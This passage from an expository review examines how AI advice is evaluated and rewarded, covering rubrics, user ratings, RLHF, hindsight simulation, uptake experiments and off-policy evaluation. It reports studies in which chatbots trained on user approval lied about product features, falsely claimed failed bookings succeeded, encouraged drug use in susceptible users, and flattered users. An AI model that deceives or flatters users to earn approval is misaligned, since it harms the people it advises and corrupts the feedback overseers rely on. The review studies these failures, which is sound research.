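The "experts" were online workers who said they had jobs such as teacher, counsellor, personal trainer or human resources officer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may not technically be experts. When the raters ranked replies by long-term benefit, the models' lead over Reddit grew, but the raters only imagined someone following the advice for several months.

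Length may also have affected the judgments. In a second study with 49 raters, a language model's edits lengthened the top Reddit replies from an average of about 113 words to 317. The raters ranked these above the three other sets of edited replies for overall quality. Reddit replies that a model edited using raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last. When the raters considered long-term benefit, edited GPT-4o replies came first. A developer who trained on these rankings would get a different adviser depending on which question the raters answered.

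### Whether high scores lead to good results

A rubric can reward an adviser for telling the mother to go to hospital, but the grader has no record of whether she goes. She may have no car, or she may have two other children asleep upstairs. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the grader is given the patient's full profile, including facts the adviser has to ask for. This gives the adviser an incentive to ask, but asking can only reveal what would stop the patient from acting on the advice if the profile includes it.

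The weights in these rubrics are guesses about what helps. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another, and because its criteria have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. The rubrics record what the profession believes, as do the customary standards that courts apply to doctors.

To set the weights properly, a developer would need to know how each sentence changes what people do and how that affects the outcome. Suppose a plain instruction to go to hospital raises the chance that the mother goes tonight from 50% to 90%, and one in ten such babies has an infection that needs treatment tonight. The instruction then gets four more babies in every hundred treated in time. The reminder to keep feeding may change nothing, because she would have kept feeding anyway, yet it earns a quarter as many points.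 The list of warning signs matters mainly if the baby stays at home, so its value depends on whether the mother followed the other advice, which fixed weights can't represent.

Some criteria could also encourage defensive advice. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a set of reusable health criteria, includes one for suggesting that the person consult a healthcare provider. That suggestion is right for the baby with a fever but not for every question.

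No computer science preprint seems to have tested whether advice with higher rubric scores leads to better outcomes for the people who receive it. *MDIA* warns that these benchmarks can't replace trials or studies of real-world outcomes. The link can fail, since in a Kenyan trial AI support improved clinicians' notes without improving patients' outcomes. A direct test would randomly assign people to two advisers with clearly different rubric scores and compare how the two groups fared.

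## Ratings by the person advised

The person advised knows things that an expert with a rubric can only guess, such as what she wants and how much effort she will make to get it. Many chatbots ask her to rate their advice with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But she usually rates it before she has acted on it, when the adviser has just influenced what she expects to happen.

### How ratings become a reward

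Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People, either paid annotators or the users themselves, compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so people prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

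r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)),

where π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers that people compared, since the reward model is less reliable for anything else.

### A rating as a forecast

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of what she gains after the conversation:

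U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what she does, r is now what that is worth to her, and γ, a number below 1, gives later gains less weight. When the conversation ends, none of this has happened yet. The most she can report is the *foresight value*, the utility she expects given what she now believes. The *hindsight value* is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, and the developer can keep the conversation out of that model. Her beliefs affect both values, because they determine what she does. But only the foresight value also depends on how well she thinks it will turn out.

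Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score buying an unsuitable set as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable set as 1. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that two of the sets have 8K resolution, she plans to buy the cheaper one and expects a utility of 1, but the hindsight value is −1. The lie therefore earns one point more than the truth when the reward is based on foresight, and one point less when it is based on hindsight. One of the chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings told this lie.

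### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice. They tested it on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat, and which online course to take. In each task, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options. The customer had one requirement and had to ask the chatbot about the features. The product details left some features unspecified, so the chatbot could exaggerate.

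The advisers were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two shops, made a decision and judged which service was better. Under immediate feedback, the customer compared the services without learning how the purchase turned out, while under *partial hindsight* it first learned whether the item met the requirement. The training data contained 10,000 comparisons for each task.

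In the shopping task, Llama-2 trained on immediate feedback got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' true utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small adviser model simulated the outcomes itself. This supports Liang and colleagues' argument that even an inaccurate simulator can help if the adviser can't influence its errors, although it doesn't show how closely simulated customers resemble real ones.

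Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a version of Llama-3 trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. They chose from a few preset questions, read the chatbot's answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep the item or return it.

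| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good.

The television purchases and their outcomes were simulated. Participants learned the result within minutes, and a table of features determined whether the advice was right. The study shows that immediate ratings can fail even on very simple questions. It is weaker evidence that delayed ratings would work for a shop owner who has to wait two years to find out how her second branch does.

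### Advice that agrees with people

Personal advice can't be checked against a table of features, and a chatbot can please people by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts. Some asked for everyday advice, some described harmful acts, and others came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. For the Reddit prompts, the researchers chose 2,000 disputes in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

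They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 0.5 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

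Cheng and colleagues also looked at the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

In one of the imagined disputes, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those told that an AI system had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that advice had little effect.

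The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with the other person.

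### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. A chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.

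The therapist chatbot learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and it treated the rest properly. To see why, suppose 60% of all users approve of responsible advice, while 90% of the susceptible 2% and 10% of everyone else approve of harmful advice. Giving everyone harmful advice would cut the approval rate from 60% to 11.6%, but giving it only to the susceptible users would raise the rate to 60.6%. That increase would be hard to notice in average ratings, and the chatbots' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed either.

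Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety training, which improved test scores more than behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

No real users took part in those experiments. Later evidence from real users is less extreme. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test, the version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts. Its tone became bubblier, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts also produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

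In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, and that this probably amplified the problem. OpenAI had also changed several other things, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show that user tests can miss such faults, since the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

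*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying questions that come before it. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore gives higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. An adviser trained this way would be less likely to ask for the information it needs. The developers use the ratings only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers, not directly as a reward.

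In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

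### The case for asking anyway

A strong argument for ratings is that people know their own aims better than anyone else does. Only the heart patient can say how much he minds living with pain. Han and colleagues make a similar point about annotators, who follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Sharma and colleagues accept that people who hand over their decisions and rate the conversation highly might really want to defer. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an awkward message may just be glad not to have to write it.

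A person can also judge some qualities immediately, such as whether the adviser answered her question and treated her with respect. Her forecast of the outcome may be useful too, if the adviser is honest. In Liang and colleagues' study, first ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly among those who used the other chatbot. This suggests that immediate ratings are informative until training rewards the adviser for distorting them.

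However, the people who leave ratings are not a random sample. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some people who notice flattery stop talking with chatbots and use them only for practical tasks. Ratings of personal advice then no longer include their disapproval.

When a person rates advice after a delay, she still draws on her knowledge of her own aims, but she can judge the advice by experience instead of predicting how it will turn out. After a GPT-4o update proved sycophantic, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The change is sensible, but a satisfied customer may still have received poor advice.

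### What hindsight ratings miss

A failure reported by Liang and colleagues shows the problem. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models certainly had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her only the $950 model did, and she bought it. The racks adjusted as promised, so she had no reason to complain, even in hindsight, and never learned that she had overpaid by $180. People in the 200-person study who bought nothing had the same difficulty, because they received no further information before their second rating. Similarly, a person who never apologises to a friend won't find out whether an apology would have saved the friendship.

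Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything about all the options. This is easy in a simulated shop, where the table contains the answers, but no such table exists for the friendship or the second branch.

Luck probably affects delayed ratings too, as it did the students' ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The effect averages out over many users if their luck is independent, but often it isn't. If interest rates rise sharply, everyone who took a fixed-rate mortgage on the AI's advice will be pleased with that advice at the same time, even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

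Missing ratings can be worse than noisy ones. Suppose heart patients who survive an operation rate the advice at 100, those who go without it rate theirs at 70, and those who die in surgery give no rating. Recommending the operation would then earn the higher average rating even if it killed 40% of patients, although its expected utility would be only 60 with death scored as 0. A developer would have to record the deaths separately and decide what score to give them.

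The rating can also come too early. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison of two pieces of advice after N periods misses at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between them, where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If the periods are months and γ is 0.97, the comparison could miss up to 94% after one month and up to 47% after two years. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic, but a rating collected a week after someone's first cigarette would also come too early to reflect the harm.

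Waiting longer gives the advice more time to change the person who does the rating. If an adviser gradually persuades her to want what she got, she becomes more satisfied even though her life is no better by her earlier standards. Path-specific objectives are meant to remove the incentive for this kind of influence.

Even an accurate, well-timed rating doesn't measure uptake, since people may be grateful for advice to do what they had already decided. To find out whether the advice changed anything, someone has to record the person's intended choice before she hears it.

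## Laboratory experiments on whether people use advice

Psychologists have a standard way to record what someone would have decided before she hears any advice. In the judge-adviser experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual measure of uptake:

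weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a participant first guesses 400 km, the adviser says 600 km, and she settles on 460 km. She moved 60 km across a gap of 200 km, so the weight of advice is 60/200, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the adviser had also said 400 km, the weight would be undefined because the gap would be zero.

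Studies typically find that participants give advice an average weight of about 0.3. Whether that is too low depends on how much the adviser knows compared with the participant. If their estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 0.3 cuts it by 42%, so the participant loses little. But if the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49%.

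The average also hides how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the rest of the time also averages 0.3, although she never compromises. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick found that weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, and most averaged their own estimates with the machine's. Whether people compromise matters for real advice, because compromising with an adviser is harmless when guessing a distance but can be dangerous with a course of treatment.

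### What changes uptake

Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how far participants moved overall, a measure called the weight of advice. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism made no difference. An AI system rewarded when people follow its advice could therefore earn more reward by sounding more expert than it is.

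*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* finds that people discount advice when they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* summarises research finding that people use paid advice more than free advice of the same quality, and that anxiety and gratitude both increase uptake. An adviser could therefore increase uptake by charging a fee or making people anxious, without improving its advice.

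People can become much less likely to use advice after seeing the adviser make a mistake. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Love and colleagues describe, participants chose between their own forecast and an algorithm's. Those who saw the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake.

People can be slow to change their minds about an AI system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a scripted AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory required. They also carried those beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the system's accuracy at the end of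 one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If people follow a chatbot's travel advice partly because it is good at grammar, rewarding uptake credits the travel advice for the quality of the grammar checking.

### Good advice that people reject

People can even be more likely to follow the worse of two pieces of advice. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analyse a game by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen and then lost their fastest cook. An algorithm applied to earlier players' records had found that the server, although slow at cooking, should cook two of the four burgers. The earlier players most often recommended that the server cook only one. New players received one of these tips, a cruder tip or none.

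| Tip | Players who followed it | Players with the best possible result in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Server cooks twice (algorithm) | 24–48% | 19% |
| Server cooks once (earlier players) | 83–88% | Under 1% |

A trainer who rewarded uptake would choose the second tip.

Many players thought it made no sense to give more cooking to the slowest worker. Others couldn't work out how to fit the tip into a plan. One player followed it once, needed 41 steps, and dropped it. He then took 38 steps in each of the remaining rounds, although the best possible result was 34. Another player also took more than 34 steps on her first attempt, but she kept following the tip and needed only 34 in every later round.

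Some players who rejected the tip still benefited from it. One ignored it for two rounds, ran into trouble, remembered it and then reached the best possible result twice. Measuring uptake immediately after the tip would have counted it as a failure for this player.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). They gave 1,298 UK participants scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

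The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the participant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
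|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated participants using the models | About 61% | About 57% |

People given a language model chose the right action no more often than the control group. They were also less likely to name a relevant condition, which about 47% of the control group did.

The conversations failed in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of them, although they could identify one almost every time when given the full scenario. People often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Second, even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation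 on average, most of them wrong, and participants had no good way to tell which one was right.

Only the second failure is a failure to use advice. In the first, the model never gave the right advice, though it might have if it had asked another question. A reward based on how accurately the model answers complete scenarios would not reflect either failure.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

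Simulated participants made the models look better than they were with real people. They also varied less than real people, and their results poorly predicted how real people did in each scenario. A developer who tested only on simulated participants would have missed much of the problem.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache can answer questions about it better than someone who has read a paragraph describing one. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Still, the trial shows that people may not benefit from using a model even when it can produce the correct answer.

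### What an ideal user could gain

If uptake depends so much on the person and the setting, a trainer might prefer to leave it out of the reward. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure advice by how much an ideal decision maker could gain from it. The measure is

value = R(D, V) − R(D),

where D is the decision the person would make alone, V is the advice, and R is the average payoff of someone who knows how often each combination goes with each outcome and always makes the best choice. Subtracting R(D) means that the adviser earns nothing for telling people what their own decisions already take into account.

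In Guo and colleagues' example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 100 points if she is caught in the rain without it and 50 if she carries it on a dry day. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and she always leaves the umbrella at home, so she loses an average of 30 points a day. An adviser forecasts rain on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If she follows the forecasts, she loses an average of 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 points a day to missed rain and 0.7 × 0.1 × 50 = 3.5 to false alarms, for a total of 9.5. The advice is therefore worth 20.5 points a day, even if she never follows it. If she already followed an identical forecast on the radio, it would be worth nothing.

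Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI systems. Both systems had an average error of about 14%, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. According to the measure, this system could add about 75% more to what people already knew. As the measure predicted, it helped people more, but only slightly, reducing their average error by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0 for the other system. People got much of the extra value only when an explanation highlighted where the AI had information they lacked, which brought the reductions to 6.9 and 5.3 points.

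People sometimes waste most of the value of advice. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. An AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the value that an ideal decision maker could extract from all the available information. People's judgments contained about 15% unaided and only about 30% after they saw the predictions.

### Where the value gets lost

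*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the AI system too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. The framework counts only the cases where the person and the system disagree.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor and an AI system disagree every time, so exactly one of them is right in each case. The system is right in 80% of the 60 routine cases and 25% of the 40 unusual ones. The doctor can see which cases are unusual, but she follows the system in 50 of the routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones.

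| How the doctor decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 42 |
| Always follows the system | 58 |
| Follows it in 50 routine and 20 unusual cases (actual) | 62 |
| Follows it 70 times, in the best cases | 73 |
| Follows it in the 60 routine cases only (ideal) | 78 |

The better of the two fixed rules gets 58 right and the ideal gets 78, so choosing well between the two opinions is worth 20 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of that amount:

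reliance loss = (78 − 73) / 20 = 25%
discrimination loss = (73 − 62) / 20 = 55%.

The doctor gets the remaining 20%. Persuading her to trust the system a little less could add at most 5 correct decisions, if she kept choosing cases as well as possible. Helping her recognise where the system fails could add 11 without changing how often she follows it.

Separating reliance loss from discrimination loss can change how researchers interpret an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help, and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the system too often, but that this caused very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the system on the wrong questions. In another experiment, about whether defendants would be re-arrested,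 people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Recording people's intended choices before they see the advice can therefore change how they use it.

### Advice that nobody can use

In the doctor's case, a trainer could reward the system for the 36 additional correct decisions that an ideal doctor would make with its help, instead of the 20 that the real doctor makes. That reward wouldn't depend on whether the real doctor used the advice. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier account of the approach, lists the reliance on an ideal decision maker as a limitation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* warns that real people may misread a recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

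The objection is that advice is not good if no real person can use it. Suppose the weather adviser always says the opposite of what she believes. An ideal user learns to reverse her forecasts, so they are still worth 20.5 points a day. Someone who takes them at face value loses an average of 55.5 points a day, compared with 30 with no advice. The measure would also give the highest score to a forecast written in code or buried on page 300 of a report.

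This objection seems to rule out using the measure as the only reward. Real users also differ from ideal ones in ways that change which advice is best, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed for a doctor who follows only some recommendations. But the measure is useful for finding out why advice isn't helping people. An adviser whose potential value is low needs more information, whereas if the potential value is high and people still gain little, the adviser needs to communicate better. The medical chatbots in the Oxford trial had both problems, since they often lacked information that the participants had, and participants often failed to use the right suggestion when they got it.

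Guo and colleagues estimate the measure by training a model to predict outcomes from past decisions and advice, then calculating the best decision in each case. This works when the decision doesn't affect what the researchers need to observe, such as whether it rains or whether a video is fake. It doesn't work when a shop owner decides against opening a second branch, because no one can observe how that branch would have done.

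### Blaming the wrong adviser

A developer might instead ask users which advice helped them. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, offer some evidence that people would answer badly. They analysed data from 26 people who each played a naval game six times with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Players had five aircraft, made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and saw their final score only at the end.

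The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they launched defensive aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend launching several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less. After a bad game, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players corrected the wrong part of their strategy and attributed the failure to the wrong adviser.

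The evidence for blame is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in play. They asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. Players may have delayed their attacks to keep aircraft for defence, without blaming the attack adviser. Some also changed their defence after losing, though often not in the direction that would have helped most. The best strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. The end-of-game display also showed every negative score as zero, so a narrow loss looked the same as a heavy one.

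If people do make this mistake, a developer who used their judgments as rewards would penalise the attack adviser for the defence adviser's faults, and collecting more judgments would not correct this. Similarly, a shop owner whose second branch fails may blame the last advice she received, or the advice she had doubted from the start. Asking her to assign the credit would teach a developer less than asking what she had planned to do, what she did after each piece of advice and what happened next.

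## Estimating the value of advice from records of past decisions

Hospitals, shops and lenders keep records of what people decided and what happened afterwards. Statisticians call such records logged data, and *off-policy evaluation* means using them to estimate how well a different way of deciding or advising would have worked. The method costs little, puts nobody's health or savings at risk, and uses real outcomes instead of ratings. However, the people in the records had reasons for their decisions, and those reasons may also explain the results.

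### What the records contain

The widely used medical database MIMIC-IV covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It includes laboratory results, drugs, fluids and procedures, and the date of death for patients who died within a year of leaving hospital. Other databases cover more hospitals or contain more frequent measurements. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes an American collection of 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals and a Swiss one that has 712 bodily measurements with a new entry every two minutes.

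None of this is a record of advice. MIMIC-IV gives the time of a doctor's order but little detail about it, and its free-text notes are discharge summaries and radiology reports. If a senior doctor talked a junior one out of an operation, the database would show only that no operation took place. The database also omits some of the evidence behind decisions. Laboratories typically report interim results of bacterial cultures to clinicians, but the database keeps only the final interpretation. A doctor who changed an antibiotic because of an interim result would appear to have changed it for no reason.

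Companies that give their managers algorithmic recommendations often record both the recommendation and the manager's choice. These override logs show whether the manager agreed with the tool, but not whether the advice changed the decision, because they don't show what the manager would have done without it. They also seldom include the manager's reasons. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that managers at the fashion retailer Zara who more often overrode a tool's markdown advice brought in less revenue. The overrides may have reduced revenue, but managers with unusual stock might have had both more reason to override the advice and lower sales.

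Companies also keep records of their experiments, which randomly assign each customer a price or web page. Random assignment removes the confounding, but only for the versions the company tried. The recorded outcome is usually a click or a sale, which may matter little to the customer.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Many records contain outcomes only for cases that the past decision maker treated in a certain way. For example, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem.

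In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. When an officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no such record when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved. The company could therefore test whether the system was better at refusing people, but not whether it could safely lend to more of them.

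*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a system trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), when the developer wants P(Y | X). Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts, and D = 1 is the decision that reveals the outcome. Suppose 100 loan applicants have low incomes on paper. Loan officers meet them all and lend to the 20 who seem most reliable, and 18 of these repay. The system learns that 90% of low-income applicants repay. If half of the other 80 would have repaid, the true figure is 58%.

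The person advised can have the same problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarise a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which someone learns whether a machine was right only if she acts, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. Even if she is fully rational, she may never learn how accurate the machine is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

Differences between decision makers can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, 100 to each. A lenient judge releases 90, and a strict one releases 70, of whom 10 fail to return. Researchers can take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 20 with the highest risk as predicted by an algorithm. If 7 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison is known. Lakkaraju and colleagues call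 this method contraction. It can't test an algorithm that would release someone the lenient judge detained.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops related methods to study bail judges who overrule an algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. *Learning under selective labels* instead has the system learn from human experts' decisions in cases where the experts are very confident. This fills the gap in the data, but the system will also copy any mistake the experts share.

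A randomized trial can also get round the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that if researchers randomly give only some decision makers an AI system's recommendations, they can estimate the difference between the two groups' error rates, even though they can't know either rate. The paper applies the method to a trial with bail judges.

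The loan company example shows why this works. Suppose one group of officers has AI help and another doesn't, and each group sees 100 applicants and approves 60. Without help, 50 of the 60 repay. With help, 54 do. Because the applicants were divided at random, both groups of applicants should contain about the same number who would repay. The officers with help must therefore have wrongly refused about 4 fewer good applicants, although nobody knows how many good applicants either group refused. They also made 4 fewer bad loans, so they made about 8 fewer mistakes per 100 applicants.

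### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied the car-parts retailer whose merchants overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations. The tool flagged products that were selling badly so that stores could stop stocking them, but the merchants often kept them. The retailer's log could show how a product sold after a merchant kept it, but not what the store would have earned by following the tool.

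The retailer filled this gap by following the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores, and the merchants in the rest, for each product in the main analysis. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but for products new to the market they raised it by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the products were older. An algorithm has no sales history for new products, but merchants can ask suppliers how a part is selling. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that merchants do this all the time.

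The tool would have learned to keep old stock that lost money if it had been rewarded for agreeing with the merchants, and rewarding the merchants for obeying it would have wasted their knowledge of new products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues likewise used two field experiments to measure how managers' overrides of pricing algorithms affect sales at Zalando, an online retailer. Most organisations have only records of past decisions, so they need a statistical method in place of an experiment.

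### Reweighting past cases

Suppose a hospital's records cover 200 patients who received treatment A or treatment B.

| Patients | Given A | Recovered on A | Given B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| 100 severe | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

B has the higher recovery rate in both groups, yet A looks far better overall. This is confounding by severity, since doctors gave A mainly to patients who were likely to recover anyway.

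The propensity is the probability that the past decision maker would take a given action in a given situation. Here a mild patient had a propensity of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and a severe patient had the reverse. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each outcome by the propensity of the treatment that the patient received. A mild patient who received B counts five times, because she stands for five mild patients, four of whom received A. For any new policy π, the estimate is

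V = (1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] y,

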